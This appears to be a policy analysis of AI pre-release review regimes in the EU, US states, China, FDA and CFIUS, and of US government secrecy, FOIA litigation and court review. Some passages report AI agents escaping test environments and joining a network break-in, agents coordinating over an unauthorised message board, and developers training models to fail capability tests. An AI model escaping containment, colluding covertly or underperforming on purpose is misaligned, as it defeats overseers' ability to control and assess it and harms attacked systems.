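| China's generative AI rules | Opening a service that could sway public opinion | None in the rules | The service waits, in practice | Refusal to register, or suspension | None in the rules |
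| US drug approval | Selling a new drug | Usually 8 or 12 months, as a target | The company waits | Refusal | Hearing, then a federal appeals court |
| US drug trials | First tests on people | 30 days | The trial may begin | "Clinical hold" | Mainly within the agency |
| CFIUS | Foreign takeovers and some smaller investments | 30 days for a short filing, 90 or more for a full one | The deal can usually close, but without protection | The president can block or undo it | Very limited |

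### Europe's duties without approval

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", roughly a risk of serious harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one the US set in 2023. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model does not carry systemic risk. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to the Commission.

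A developer that has met its duties can release a model at any time without the Commission's approval, even if the Commission has not seen it. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them by investigating, ordering corrections and imposing fines date only from August 2, 2026, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

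The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% figure is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million. A developer with sales of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion, more than most companies would gain by ignoring the rules for a month.

The Commission can also demand access to the model itself. Article 92 of the Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model when a developer's documents don't show whether it is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. The office can require access through a software connection, ask for source code and appoint outside experts, all of which American testers can do only with the developer's consent. Each request must state its legal basis, reasons and deadline.

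Under Article 93, the Commission may also ask a developer to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article calls this a "request", but a developer that ignores it faces the same fines. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare the matter closed. Anthropic made comparable promises in June, but the published accounts of Lutnick's letter mention no assurance that the matter was closed.

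This procedure would have suited Claude Fable 5 better than an export control did, because it applies to the model and does not depend on anyone's nationality. Anthropic could have recalled the model within hours. Unlike the American framework, the Act also covers open-weight models above the threshold, but a recall would come too late for them.

A developer can contest a fine at two stages. Under Article 101, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Detailed rules on written replies, access to the case file and time limits came into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

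### The first European cases

The July break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents may become the first test of these powers. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information, asking for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

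The companies have a serious defence, because the Act exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test environment. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Stanciuc notes that legal experts had doubted in October that the Act extends that far. The exemption is probably a better defence for a model that was still unreleased than for one already on sale, and the OpenAI case involved at least one unreleased model.

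Timing is another difficulty, because both companies disclosed the break-ins in July, after the duties had begun but before the Commission could enforce them. The Commission may have to rely on what the companies did, or failed to do, from August onwards.

The EU's AI Office needs enough staff to build even a strong case. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the research group Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

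California and New York require even less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Both states can fine a company that breaks these rules, but neither requires an official's approval before a model is released. Like Biden's reporting duty, the laws compel disclosure, but they also make part of the information public.

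### China's registry

China comes closest to compulsory approval of AI. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English translation from the legal archive AGORA, took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. In practice, these services include ordinary chatbots.

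Article 17 does not say that registration and assessment must come before launch, and the Measures never call the result a licence. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* nevertheless interprets the article as requiring registration and a passed assessment before release. According to Loesel, registration was meant to be a light requirement after launch, but regulators began to withhold it until a model satisfied them.

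This history matters to the American argument because a filing duty became a licence while still being called a filing. China's general licensing law entitles applicants to a decision by a deadline and, if they are refused, to reasons and a way to challenge the refusal. A filing is not formally a licence, and the Interim Measures themselves contain no deadline for the regulator, no rule for what happens if it doesn't respond, and no appeal. An American developer is in a similar position when it waits for a "green light" that officials say nobody needs.

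The registry handles far more products than any American scheme would. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Officials in Beijing put the average filing time there at two months, GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports. If filing takes as long in the rest of the country, regulators are processing about 133 applications that will succeed at any given time, plus those that will fail.

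They manage this partly by dividing the work. If a company builds an app on somebody else's registered model, it registers with the local office instead of repeating the national filing. By the end of October, 955 apps and functions had been registered this way. An American licensing law could borrow this idea, so that a hospital's scheduling assistant would not need its own review merely because it runs on a covered model.

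Developers do much of the testing. The national standard, in force since November 2025 and translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), lists 31 risks and specifies a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. At least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. Separate sets of at least 500 questions each check that the model refuses what it should and answers what it should. Compliance is formally optional, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) finds that the standard is now a de facto benchmark for registration.

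Developers need more than a good score to register a model. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a Bit Wise explainer based on the 2024 draft, reports that the authorities also get access before launch and run their own tests. Provincial offices often want higher scores than the standard requires. The technology company NetEase, which sells compliance services, advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions.

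The tests mostly measure whether a chatbot says things the government dislikes. The first group of risks begins with incitement to subvert state power, and the later ones include discrimination, copyright infringement and defamation. The 31 risks do not include skill at hacking or designing a pathogen, although "endangering national security" could be interpreted very broadly. An earlier technical document told developers to watch for models that write malware, copy themselves or help make biological weapons. According to Bit Wise, the 2024 draft omitted that passage.

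The focus on content also explains why China can use a pass mark. A 90% standard on 2,000 questions allows 200 bad answers, which a censor can accept because filters and human monitors catch many of them later. The same standard would be useless for hacking, because a model that broke into a network in one of every ten attempts, at the $168 per attempt that GPT-6.2 Astra needed on AISI's range, would cost an attacker about $1,700 per successful break-in.

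Loesel treats China as a warning that a review for cyberweapons will grow into a review of opinions, with officials asking why a model disagrees with federal policy. But China's rules have covered political content from the start, so they are weak evidence for this kind of expansion. China is better evidence that whoever controls a model's launch date can add conditions that no law mentions.

China's rules have two gaps that an American law could easily repeat. First, they do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so they would not have covered an agent that escaped from an internal test. Second, they regulate services, and a laboratory that publishes model weights for foreigners to download is not obviously providing a service to the Chinese public. This may be one reason the registry has not slowed the country's open-weight releases.

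Updates are a problem in China too. The standard requires a new in-house assessment after "important" updates, but Bit Wise found little guidance on which updates count as important.

### Two clocks for a new drug

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies opposite defaults to testing a new drug on people and to selling it. A company that wants to run a trial files an application with its laboratory and animal data and its plan for the trial. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the trial may begin. To sell the drug, the company must wait for the FDA to approve it, however long that takes.

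Under a 1938 US law, a new drug could go on sale 60 days after the company applied unless the FDA stepped in. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60-day period. By late 1961 doctors had connected the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. The next year Congress barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it, and also made them prove that their drugs work.

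The older rule protected Americans in that case only because one reviewer stubbornly kept restarting the review period. This is the best argument against letting an AI developer release a model whenever the testers miss a deadline. Testers who are short of time will tend to miss deadlines on difficult models, which most need attention.

The 30-day rule for trials has lasted because a trial exposes few people at first. The first phase often has a few dozen volunteers, whom doctors watch closely. Later phases involve hundreds and then thousands of patients. If something goes wrong, the FDA can impose a clinical hold, which stops the trial, and must explain its reasons in writing.

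The partner stage of an AI release is somewhat like a clinical trial, but two differences weaken the case for giving it the same gentler default. Access is limited and revocable, as it was when about 20 companies had GPT-5.6 during its preview and OpenAI could have cut any of them off. However, a trial produces the evidence that the FDA later relies on, while a preview shows whether a model is useful and whether its filters annoy honest customers. It provides little evidence about what a criminal would do with the model. Trial volunteers also accept the danger for themselves, whereas the victims of a leaked model would be outsiders who had not agreed to the risk.

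### An "FDA for AI"

Several researchers have described how approval of AI models might work. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) propose involving regulators at each stage, as with drugs, so that fewer risks emerge after approval. Developers would need permission both to train and to release a model, and would have to show that it is safe. Mark and Scher also draw on aviation, where the regulator certifies a design and then its manufacture, and on nuclear power, where a company needs separate permits to build and operate a reactor.

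Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, also favours approval, but lists preparations needed before applying it to frontier models. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more sceptical in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They think approval is a poor fit when the regulated product can't be defined exactly and when the possible harms are too uncertain to assign probabilities to.

The biggest difficulty is that the FDA approves a drug for a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure in adults with hypertension. The trial can then measure an endpoint, a result chosen in advance, such as the average fall in blood pressure after 12 weeks compared with a placebo. Reviewers can weigh that benefit against the side effects in the same patients.

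A general-purpose model has no stated use and no endpoint for a trial to measure. It drafts contracts, tutors children and finds security holes, which can be helpful or harmful depending on who is asking for them. No trial could average over all of its uses. The FDA's method works well enough for AI products with a defined purpose, such as a program that looks for tumours in scans, because their results can be judged right or wrong. The agency had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, as Salvador notes.

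Defenders of the analogy can point out that doctors often prescribe drugs for uses the FDA never approved, so the agency doesn't control every use of a drug either. They can also propose that a regulator ask a narrower question than whether a model is safe, such as whether the version on sale, with its safeguards on, substantially helps an attacker break into a defended network. AISI already measures part of that with its cyber ranges. Such a review would have something like an endpoint, but it would cover only one danger, and the public would learn nothing about the others from an approval.

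Drug-style review would also be slow relative to AI releases. The FDA normally aims to decide on a new drug within 12 months, or eight for an urgent one. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after about 11 weeks, and at that pace four newer versions would be out before a 12-month review finished. An approved drug also remains the same molecule, whereas a developer can change a model's behaviour overnight, and outsiders can discover a new jailbreak even if the developer changes nothing.

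The FDA's way of paying for reviewers would work better for AI. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the agency hire more staff and meet its deadlines, and an application with clinical data now costs more than $4 million. A leading AI developer could easily afford a fee on that scale, and the money would greatly help a testing office with CAISI's staffing problems. The usual objection is that an agency funded by fees becomes eager to please the companies that pay them. Congress can reduce that danger by charging the same fee whatever the agency decides.

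### CFIUS and the safe harbour

CFIUS, a committee of officials from several departments chaired by the Treasury, examines foreign investments for national security risks. The parties to most deals can choose whether to notify it. They can submit a short declaration, which the committee assesses in 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a 45-day review, often followed by a 45-day investigation. If the committee finds a risk, it usually negotiates conditions, such as keeping foreign staff away from sensitive data. If that fails, the president can prohibit the deal.

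Parties may close a deal without notifying CFIUS, but the committee can still review it years later. The Chinese games company Kunlun bought the dating app Grindr in two steps, in 2016 and 2018, without notifying the committee. In 2019 the committee made Kunlun agree to sell Grindr, reportedly because of the personal data the app held, and Kunlun sold it the next year.

Once CFIUS clears a deal, the government generally cannot reopen it unless the parties gave false or incomplete information or seriously broke the conditions they had agreed to. This "safe harbour" is the main reason to file a voluntary notice. The buyer accepts a few months of delay in return for protection against a future president unwinding the purchase.

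Of the four systems, CFIUS most resembles the June order. Under both, a company may lawfully decline to submit to review, but it knows what may happen if it does. The reviewing officials rely on classified intelligence, and the two sides bargain in private. Kessler's remark to Congress about "tools at our disposal" described for AI roughly what lawyers tell foreign buyers about CFIUS.

The threat behind CFIUS has a much firmer legal basis. President Ford created the committee by executive order in 1975, with no power to block anything. Congress gave the president that power in 1988, in an amendment to the Defense Production Act, and in 2018 it made filing compulsory for some investments in sensitive technology and some by foreign governments. The June order is at the stage CFIUS was at in 1975, and its force comes from export controls that Congress wrote for a different purpose. The history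 of CFIUS supports David Sacks's fear that voluntary review could become compulsory, although the change took 43 years and two acts of Congress, and most deals are still exempt from compulsory filing.

The order also has no equivalent of the safe harbour. Fable 5 was forcibly withdrawn three days after its launch, even though the government had tested it. In the earlier example with invented costs, a developer that still faced a 10% risk of withdrawal after review would join only if its risk without review was above 35%. A perfect safe harbour would lower that threshold to 25%. The government could therefore attract more companies by promising not to act against models it has cleared, without increasing the threat to companies that stay out.

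The government could therefore attract more companies without threatening them any harder, simply by promising to leave a cleared model alone.

A safe harbour is harder to promise for a model than for a takeover. The facts of a deal are mostly fixed once it closes, but a model's flaws can emerge after launch, as the jailbreak that alarmed officials in June did. No one has shown that Anthropic misled the testers, so a safe harbour on CFIUS's terms would have protected Fable 5 even if the jailbreak had been as bad as Sacks said. Officials would insist on an exception for serious new evidence. If that exception left a 5% risk of withdrawal, the developer's break-even point would rise to 30%, and a loosely worded exception would make the safe harbour worthless.

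CFIUS could force Kunlun to sell Grindr, but it could not undo any earlier access to the data. Similarly, withdrawing a closed model stops further use, but attackers keep whatever they have already found or copied.

CFIUS is also a poor model for accountability. Courts cannot review the president's finding that a deal threatens national security, although a federal appeals court held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that the companies must at least see the unclassified evidence. The committee publishes yearly statistics but keeps individual filings confidential. Foreign buyers tolerate this partly because they can invest elsewhere, but an American AI developer has no such alternative when its main product is under review.

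## What the government keeps secret about the framework

The White House has published neither the results of its AI model reviews nor the rules for them, whereas CFIUS keeps individual filings confidential but publishes its rules. On August 3, the day officials announced that the framework was finished, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the framework, quotes what an unnamed White House official told Axios about the unclassified parts: "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

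### Six things that could be secret

The government has the strongest case for keeping the test questions secret. A detailed hacking task shows attackers which techniques government experts consider promising, and a developer that knew the tasks could train its model on them. Developers usually do this to raise a score, but here some would want to lower it, because a low score keeps a model out of review. Suppose the threshold is 60 tasks out of 100 and a model solves 62. A developer that knew three of the solved tasks could train the model to fail them, lowering its score to 59. The model would then escape designation, even though it would be just as good at breaking into real networks.

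Under voluntary review, a developer has less reason to cheat because it can decline to be tested. Mandatory review would give it a much stronger motive, so testers would have to guard their questions more closely. But secrecy prevents outside experts from checking the questions for mistakes. Officials could reduce this problem by publishing old tasks that have become too easy for new models.

Publishing the threshold would reveal less than publishing the test tasks. An attacker who has never seen the test can't use a score like 60 out of 100, though a developer could use it to stop training just short of the threshold. De Mooy asks officials to state in unclassified form which kinds of capability trigger review, how strong the evidence must be, and how the NSA director decides. They could do this without revealing the threshold.

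The rules of participation include how a company applies, when the 30 days start and who may handle the model. Officials have a reason to black out where the government stores unreleased models, since those details could help a thief. They may also want secrecy so they can change the terms or offer different developers different deals. But a company needs the rules to decide whether to join, and without them its customers and Congress can't tell whether officials treat developers equally.

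Publishing a list of trusted partners could help rivals and attackers, but keeping it secret could hide favouritism. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Trump takes a close personal interest in how much companies give to his political causes, and raises the concern that money could influence which AI companies get favourable treatment. The request gives no example of this happening.

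If testers find a way around a particular model's filters, attackers could use the report until the developer fixes the fault. Much of the danger passes after the fix, and some facts about a review are hardly sensitive. De Mooy thinks officials should classify technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. At a minimum, she wants yearly figures on all three and a prompt public notice whenever a review leads to a restriction. One drawback of disclosure is that companies would advertise good results, and customers might mistake a pass on a hacking test for proof that the model is safe in general.

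Disclosing the legal basis for the review seems unlikely to help an attacker. Government lawyers need to give candid advice, including about weak points in the government's case, which is a good reason to keep their memos private. But officials can name the statute they rely on without releasing a memo. Protect Democracy argues that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify".

### The senators and the coalition

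In early August, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House and several departments to ask how the government decides that a model is too risky. Kirsten Gillibrand led the group (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). That format would have let officials explain the rules while protecting the tests.

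According to CyberScoop, the senators argued that Congress had delegated the power to control exports and that officials who used it had to keep Congress fully informed. Mark Warner, who signed the letter, is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee and regularly sees highly classified material, so the need to keep secrets from attackers doesn't explain why he had to ask for information.

The senators also warned that a "black-box" process could drive customers to Chinese models. As evidence, they cited the share price of one Chinese laboratory on a US trade blacklist, which nearly doubled while Anthropic was under export controls. This is weak evidence, since a share price can move for many reasons in less than three weeks, and the controls probably worried customers more than the secrecy did. For the longer term, the senators asked for a public framework written into law, according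 to MeriTalk.

Twenty-eight organisations from the left and right asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The letter thanks the administration for its work on AI, then insists that the framework "must be public" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Some people who generally want less regulation also support publication. Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute had criticised the secrecy a month earlier in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*.

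### *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*

The most detailed official answer about what is secret came out of a lawsuit. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, which agencies must release unless one of nine exemptions applies. On August 7 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS). It asked for the framework's text and for records showing which companies were involved and what legal authority the framework rested on. It also asked for the equivalent records on the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

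ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". BIS and the Treasury missed the ten-day deadline for deciding whether to speed up the request, and the science office told Protect Democracy to resubmit the request by another route.

Protect Democracy sued in federal court in Washington on September 1 and asked for an order to release the records by the end of the month. Its lawyers argued in the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) that the information would soon be out of date because new models were already going through review. California legislators were also about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists a supporting declaration from one of them, Josh Becker.

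The science office then released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who was given a copy, learned little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces some of the pages.

On September 15 the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the text of the framework, the Gold Eagle terms given to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. Protect Democracy no longer asked directly which developers take part in the review.

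On October 30 ONCD replied for all four agencies that they had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite the September agreement, though that agreement was to search for records, not to release them. The agencies did supply an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises.

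| Withheld records | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

ONCD says the 28 messages identify partners "cleared" for access to a covered model before its release. In July a White House official had told CNBC that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases. That statement is hard to reconcile with government emails telling developers which customers have been cleared. The messages' dates also suggest that the government kept clearing customers after the trouble over GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 in June, and after officials had finished the framework.

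The only record the government offered on legal authority is a draft of the June order, written nine days before Trump signed it. It includes discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If the agencies searched properly, they hold no later document that identifies a legal basis for the finished framework. The NSA and CAISI might hold one, but Protect Democracy did not sue them. The index also lists no terms for companies that join Gold Eagle.

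### The four exemptions

**Exemption 1** protects information that officials have properly classified for national security. ONCD wrote that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage". Yet in August an official had called the framework unclassified, and the June order applies the word "classified" only to the benchmarking process. Someone may have classified the document later. The government's rules allow this even after a FOIA request arrives, provided a senior official takes part. The August remark may also have been careless. It probably won't help a requester much in court, because judges usually require an official, on-the-record disclosure before they treat a secret as public.

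**Exemption 3** applies when another statute requires secrecy. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about threats and defences that companies share with it. A developer's report of a software flaw fits that description well, but a framework that officials wrote or a government email listing approved customers does not obviously fit. Winning on this exemption could still help the government a lot. FOIA Advisor reports a 2026 ruling in which a court held that agencies need not release the harmless parts of a record properly withheld under Exemption 3.

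**Exemption 4** covers trade secrets and confidential business information that the government got from others. ONCD says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that it received for national security purposes. This is plausible because companies commonly guard such lists, but the claim would be weaker for a partner that had announced its own early access.

**Exemption 5** protects internal government communications that would be privileged in a lawsuit, including legal advice, discussions before a decision and communications with the president. The draft order fits this exemption easily, but the framework fits less well because it is a finished policy and officials have shown it to companies. In 2013 a federal judge ordered the Obama administration to release an unclassified presidential directive on development aid, partly because officials had circulated it well beyond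 the president's close advisers. Protect Democracy could make a similar argument about the framework, although the government now claims it is classified.

A judge would consider these claims afresh. Courts interpret the exemptions narrowly and the agency has to justify its refusal, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in another FOIA case. But judges give considerable weight to officials' sworn statements about national security, and the government needs only one valid exemption for each record. It therefore has a good chance of keeping the draft order and the partners' names secret. Its case for withholding every word of the framework looks weaker, but it could still win on Exemption 1 alone. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by November 6.

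### Voluntary terms that outsiders cannot read

A company can voluntarily accept secret terms. Defence contractors routinely do so after their staff get clearances and read the contract, and OpenAI or Google can do much the same with the framework. But Axios reported in August that the White House would give details only to companies in the process, so a developer that officials haven't briefed might have to join before it could find out what joining involves. Semafor predicted this problem on the day of the first briefing.

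Calling the review voluntary also makes secrecy easier. Agencies normally have to publish general rules that bind the public. Under FOIA, an agency that fails to publish such a rule can't penalise people under it unless they actually knew its terms. A compulsory review would therefore need public rules, even if its test questions stayed classified. If developers treat the voluntary review as a licence, they are following rules that the government would normally have to publish.

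### What other testers publish

Britain's AI Security Institute has shown how much a government tester can publish. Its report on the Zero Energy range names the OpenAI models, gives their results and describes the test's flaws. The institute released it only two weeks after OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra.

CAISI has published less about American models than about Chinese ones. It can download a Chinese open-weight model without promising the developer anything, while American companies share unreleased models with it in confidence. De Mooy says the reported instruction to stop issuing public assessments came in the days after Trump signed the June order. CAISI still published its evaluation of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, so any ban was either temporary or incomplete. Senator Budd's office had praised CAISI's public work on Chinese models in its June letter to the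 White House.

Private organisations have also published detailed accounts of AI hacking. Protect Democracy's complaint cites OpenAI's 37-page report on the break-in at Hugging Face, published about six weeks after the incident. On the same day, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of about 1,300 records of agents' work. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Safety researchers can now design tests for this kind of coordination, but they can't find out whether the government already has such a test.

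The NSA has a better reason for secrecy than these testers, because its benchmark may draw on methods it uses against foreign networks. But the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, reviewed the design of Zero Energy, and the institute still published its results. Protecting the NSA's hacking methods also doesn't require keeping secret when the 30 days begin or how a company applies to become a trusted partner.

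## Notice, reasons and appeal

A company can contest the refusal of an export licence in more ways than it can contest a request to delay a model. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, normally tells an applicant why it intends to refuse, as far as national security allows. The applicant has 20 days to respond and, if BIS still refuses, 45 days to appeal. When officials asked OpenAI in June to limit the release of GPT-5.6, they issued no decision, so OpenAI had no stated reasons to rebut and no refusal to appeal.

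The licence appeal is a limited right because it goes to the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler. If Anthropic had appealed the June 12 letter, it could have won only if Kessler overruled his boss, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A company with a serious grievance therefore has to go to court.

### What a court will review

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 lets people challenge "final agency action" in federal court. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court held that an action is final only when the agency has finished making its decision and the decision determines someone's rights or duties or has other legal consequences.

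*Bennett* concerned wildlife officials' opinion on how a federal irrigation project affected endangered fish. Formally, the opinion was only advice to the agency that ran the project, but that agency risked breaking the law if it ignored it. The Court therefore treated the opinion as final, and ranchers who stood to lose water could challenge it.

The table applies the two conditions to AI review.

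| Government act | Finished decision? | Legal consequences? | Open to an APA challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Unclear | None on paper | Probably not |
| NSA designation of a covered model | Yes | None at present | Probably not |
| June 12 letter to Anthropic | Yes | Yes, with criminal penalties | No, because export law is exempt |
| Refusal under a future licensing law | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless Congress rules it out |

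The NSA's designation could become open to challenge if BIS required a licence for every model the NSA designated. The designation would then determine what another agency did, much as the wildlife opinion did in *Bennett*.

The June order rules out lawsuits to enforce it, but an executive order can't take away a company's rights under a statute or the Constitution.

The exemption for export controls matters more. The Export Control Reform Act excludes decisions made under it from the APA's rules on court review. Courts can still hear constitutional claims, because the Supreme Court expects Congress to be very clear if it wants to bar them. Courts can also hear claims that officials acted entirely outside their powers, but the Supreme Court in 2025 compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", meaning they rarely succeed. A judge might therefore never have considered, under the ordinary standard,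 whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what a company would lose if it could not sue under the APA. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced on social media that defence contractors were barred from any business with the company. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treated the ban as final agency action that exceeded his authority. The judge also found that Hegseth had violated the statute on supply chain risks. The Pentagon's entire rationale, she found, was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The judge rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the government had acted outside its powers altogether. In an export case, Anthropic could have brought its constitutional claims but not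 its APA claims.

A company with a clear route to court can still lose. The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, which gives a company 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as Lawfare explains. That court rejected Anthropic's petitions on September 25. The majority held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This ruling and the California ruling can both stand, since the government itself had argued that the designations were "distinct agency actions" (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026)). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Axios expected the government to appeal the California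 ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)).

Both courts were slow by the standards of AI development. The California judgment came 171 days after Anthropic sued, and the D.C. Circuit took 200 days on an expedited schedule. A court can suspend a government action while it considers the case, but the D.C. Circuit declined to do so in April.

### When a request becomes a threat

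A company that received only a request may be able to argue that it was in effect an order. A Rhode Island commission set up to protect young people's morals had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. One large distributor withdrew the books. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the commission's conduct was unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributor was formally free to ignore the lists.

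The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously let the claim proceed. In such cases, lower courts often consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

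The wording of the GPT-5.6 request is evidence against coercion. According to every published account, officials asked OpenAI to limit the release, and nobody has reported an explicit threat. A White House official also said afterwards that OpenAI had not needed permission.

The other factors are less favourable to the government. The two White House offices that made the request could not regulate OpenAI. But Lutnick was also involved, and his department had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market two weeks earlier, so the consequences of refusing were clear without his having to state them. OpenAI complied while publicly objecting to the process, and Stratfor describes it as acting under pressure from the administration. Kessler's warning to Congress in July came too late to have influenced OpenAI in June, but it would help a developer that received a similar request today.

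The evidence of pressure is therefore fairly strong, though a court might want more proof of a threat. But *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, and officials seem to have worried about GPT-5.6's hacking ability, not about any opinion that OpenAI or the model expressed. The two precedents may not help OpenAI unless releasing a model is itself speech.

A developer punished for criticising the government would have a much better case. Anthropic won its free speech claim in August because of its own public statements, so the judge did not need to decide whether Claude's answers are speech. In its memorandum, the Pentagon had complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

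Customers and rivals would have more trouble suing. In *Bantam Books*, the publishers could sue even though the threats went to their distributor, so a company left off the GPT-5.6 list could try the same approach. But in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that social media users could not sue because they had not shown that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts. A rejected customer would have to show that officials had kept it off the list. The 28 government messages naming cleared partners might help, but the administration refuses to release them.

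### The right to see the evidence

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away a person's liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) is the most useful precedent for secret security reviews. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace used by the Navy and notified CFIUS only afterward. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects without telling the company what evidence he had relied on.

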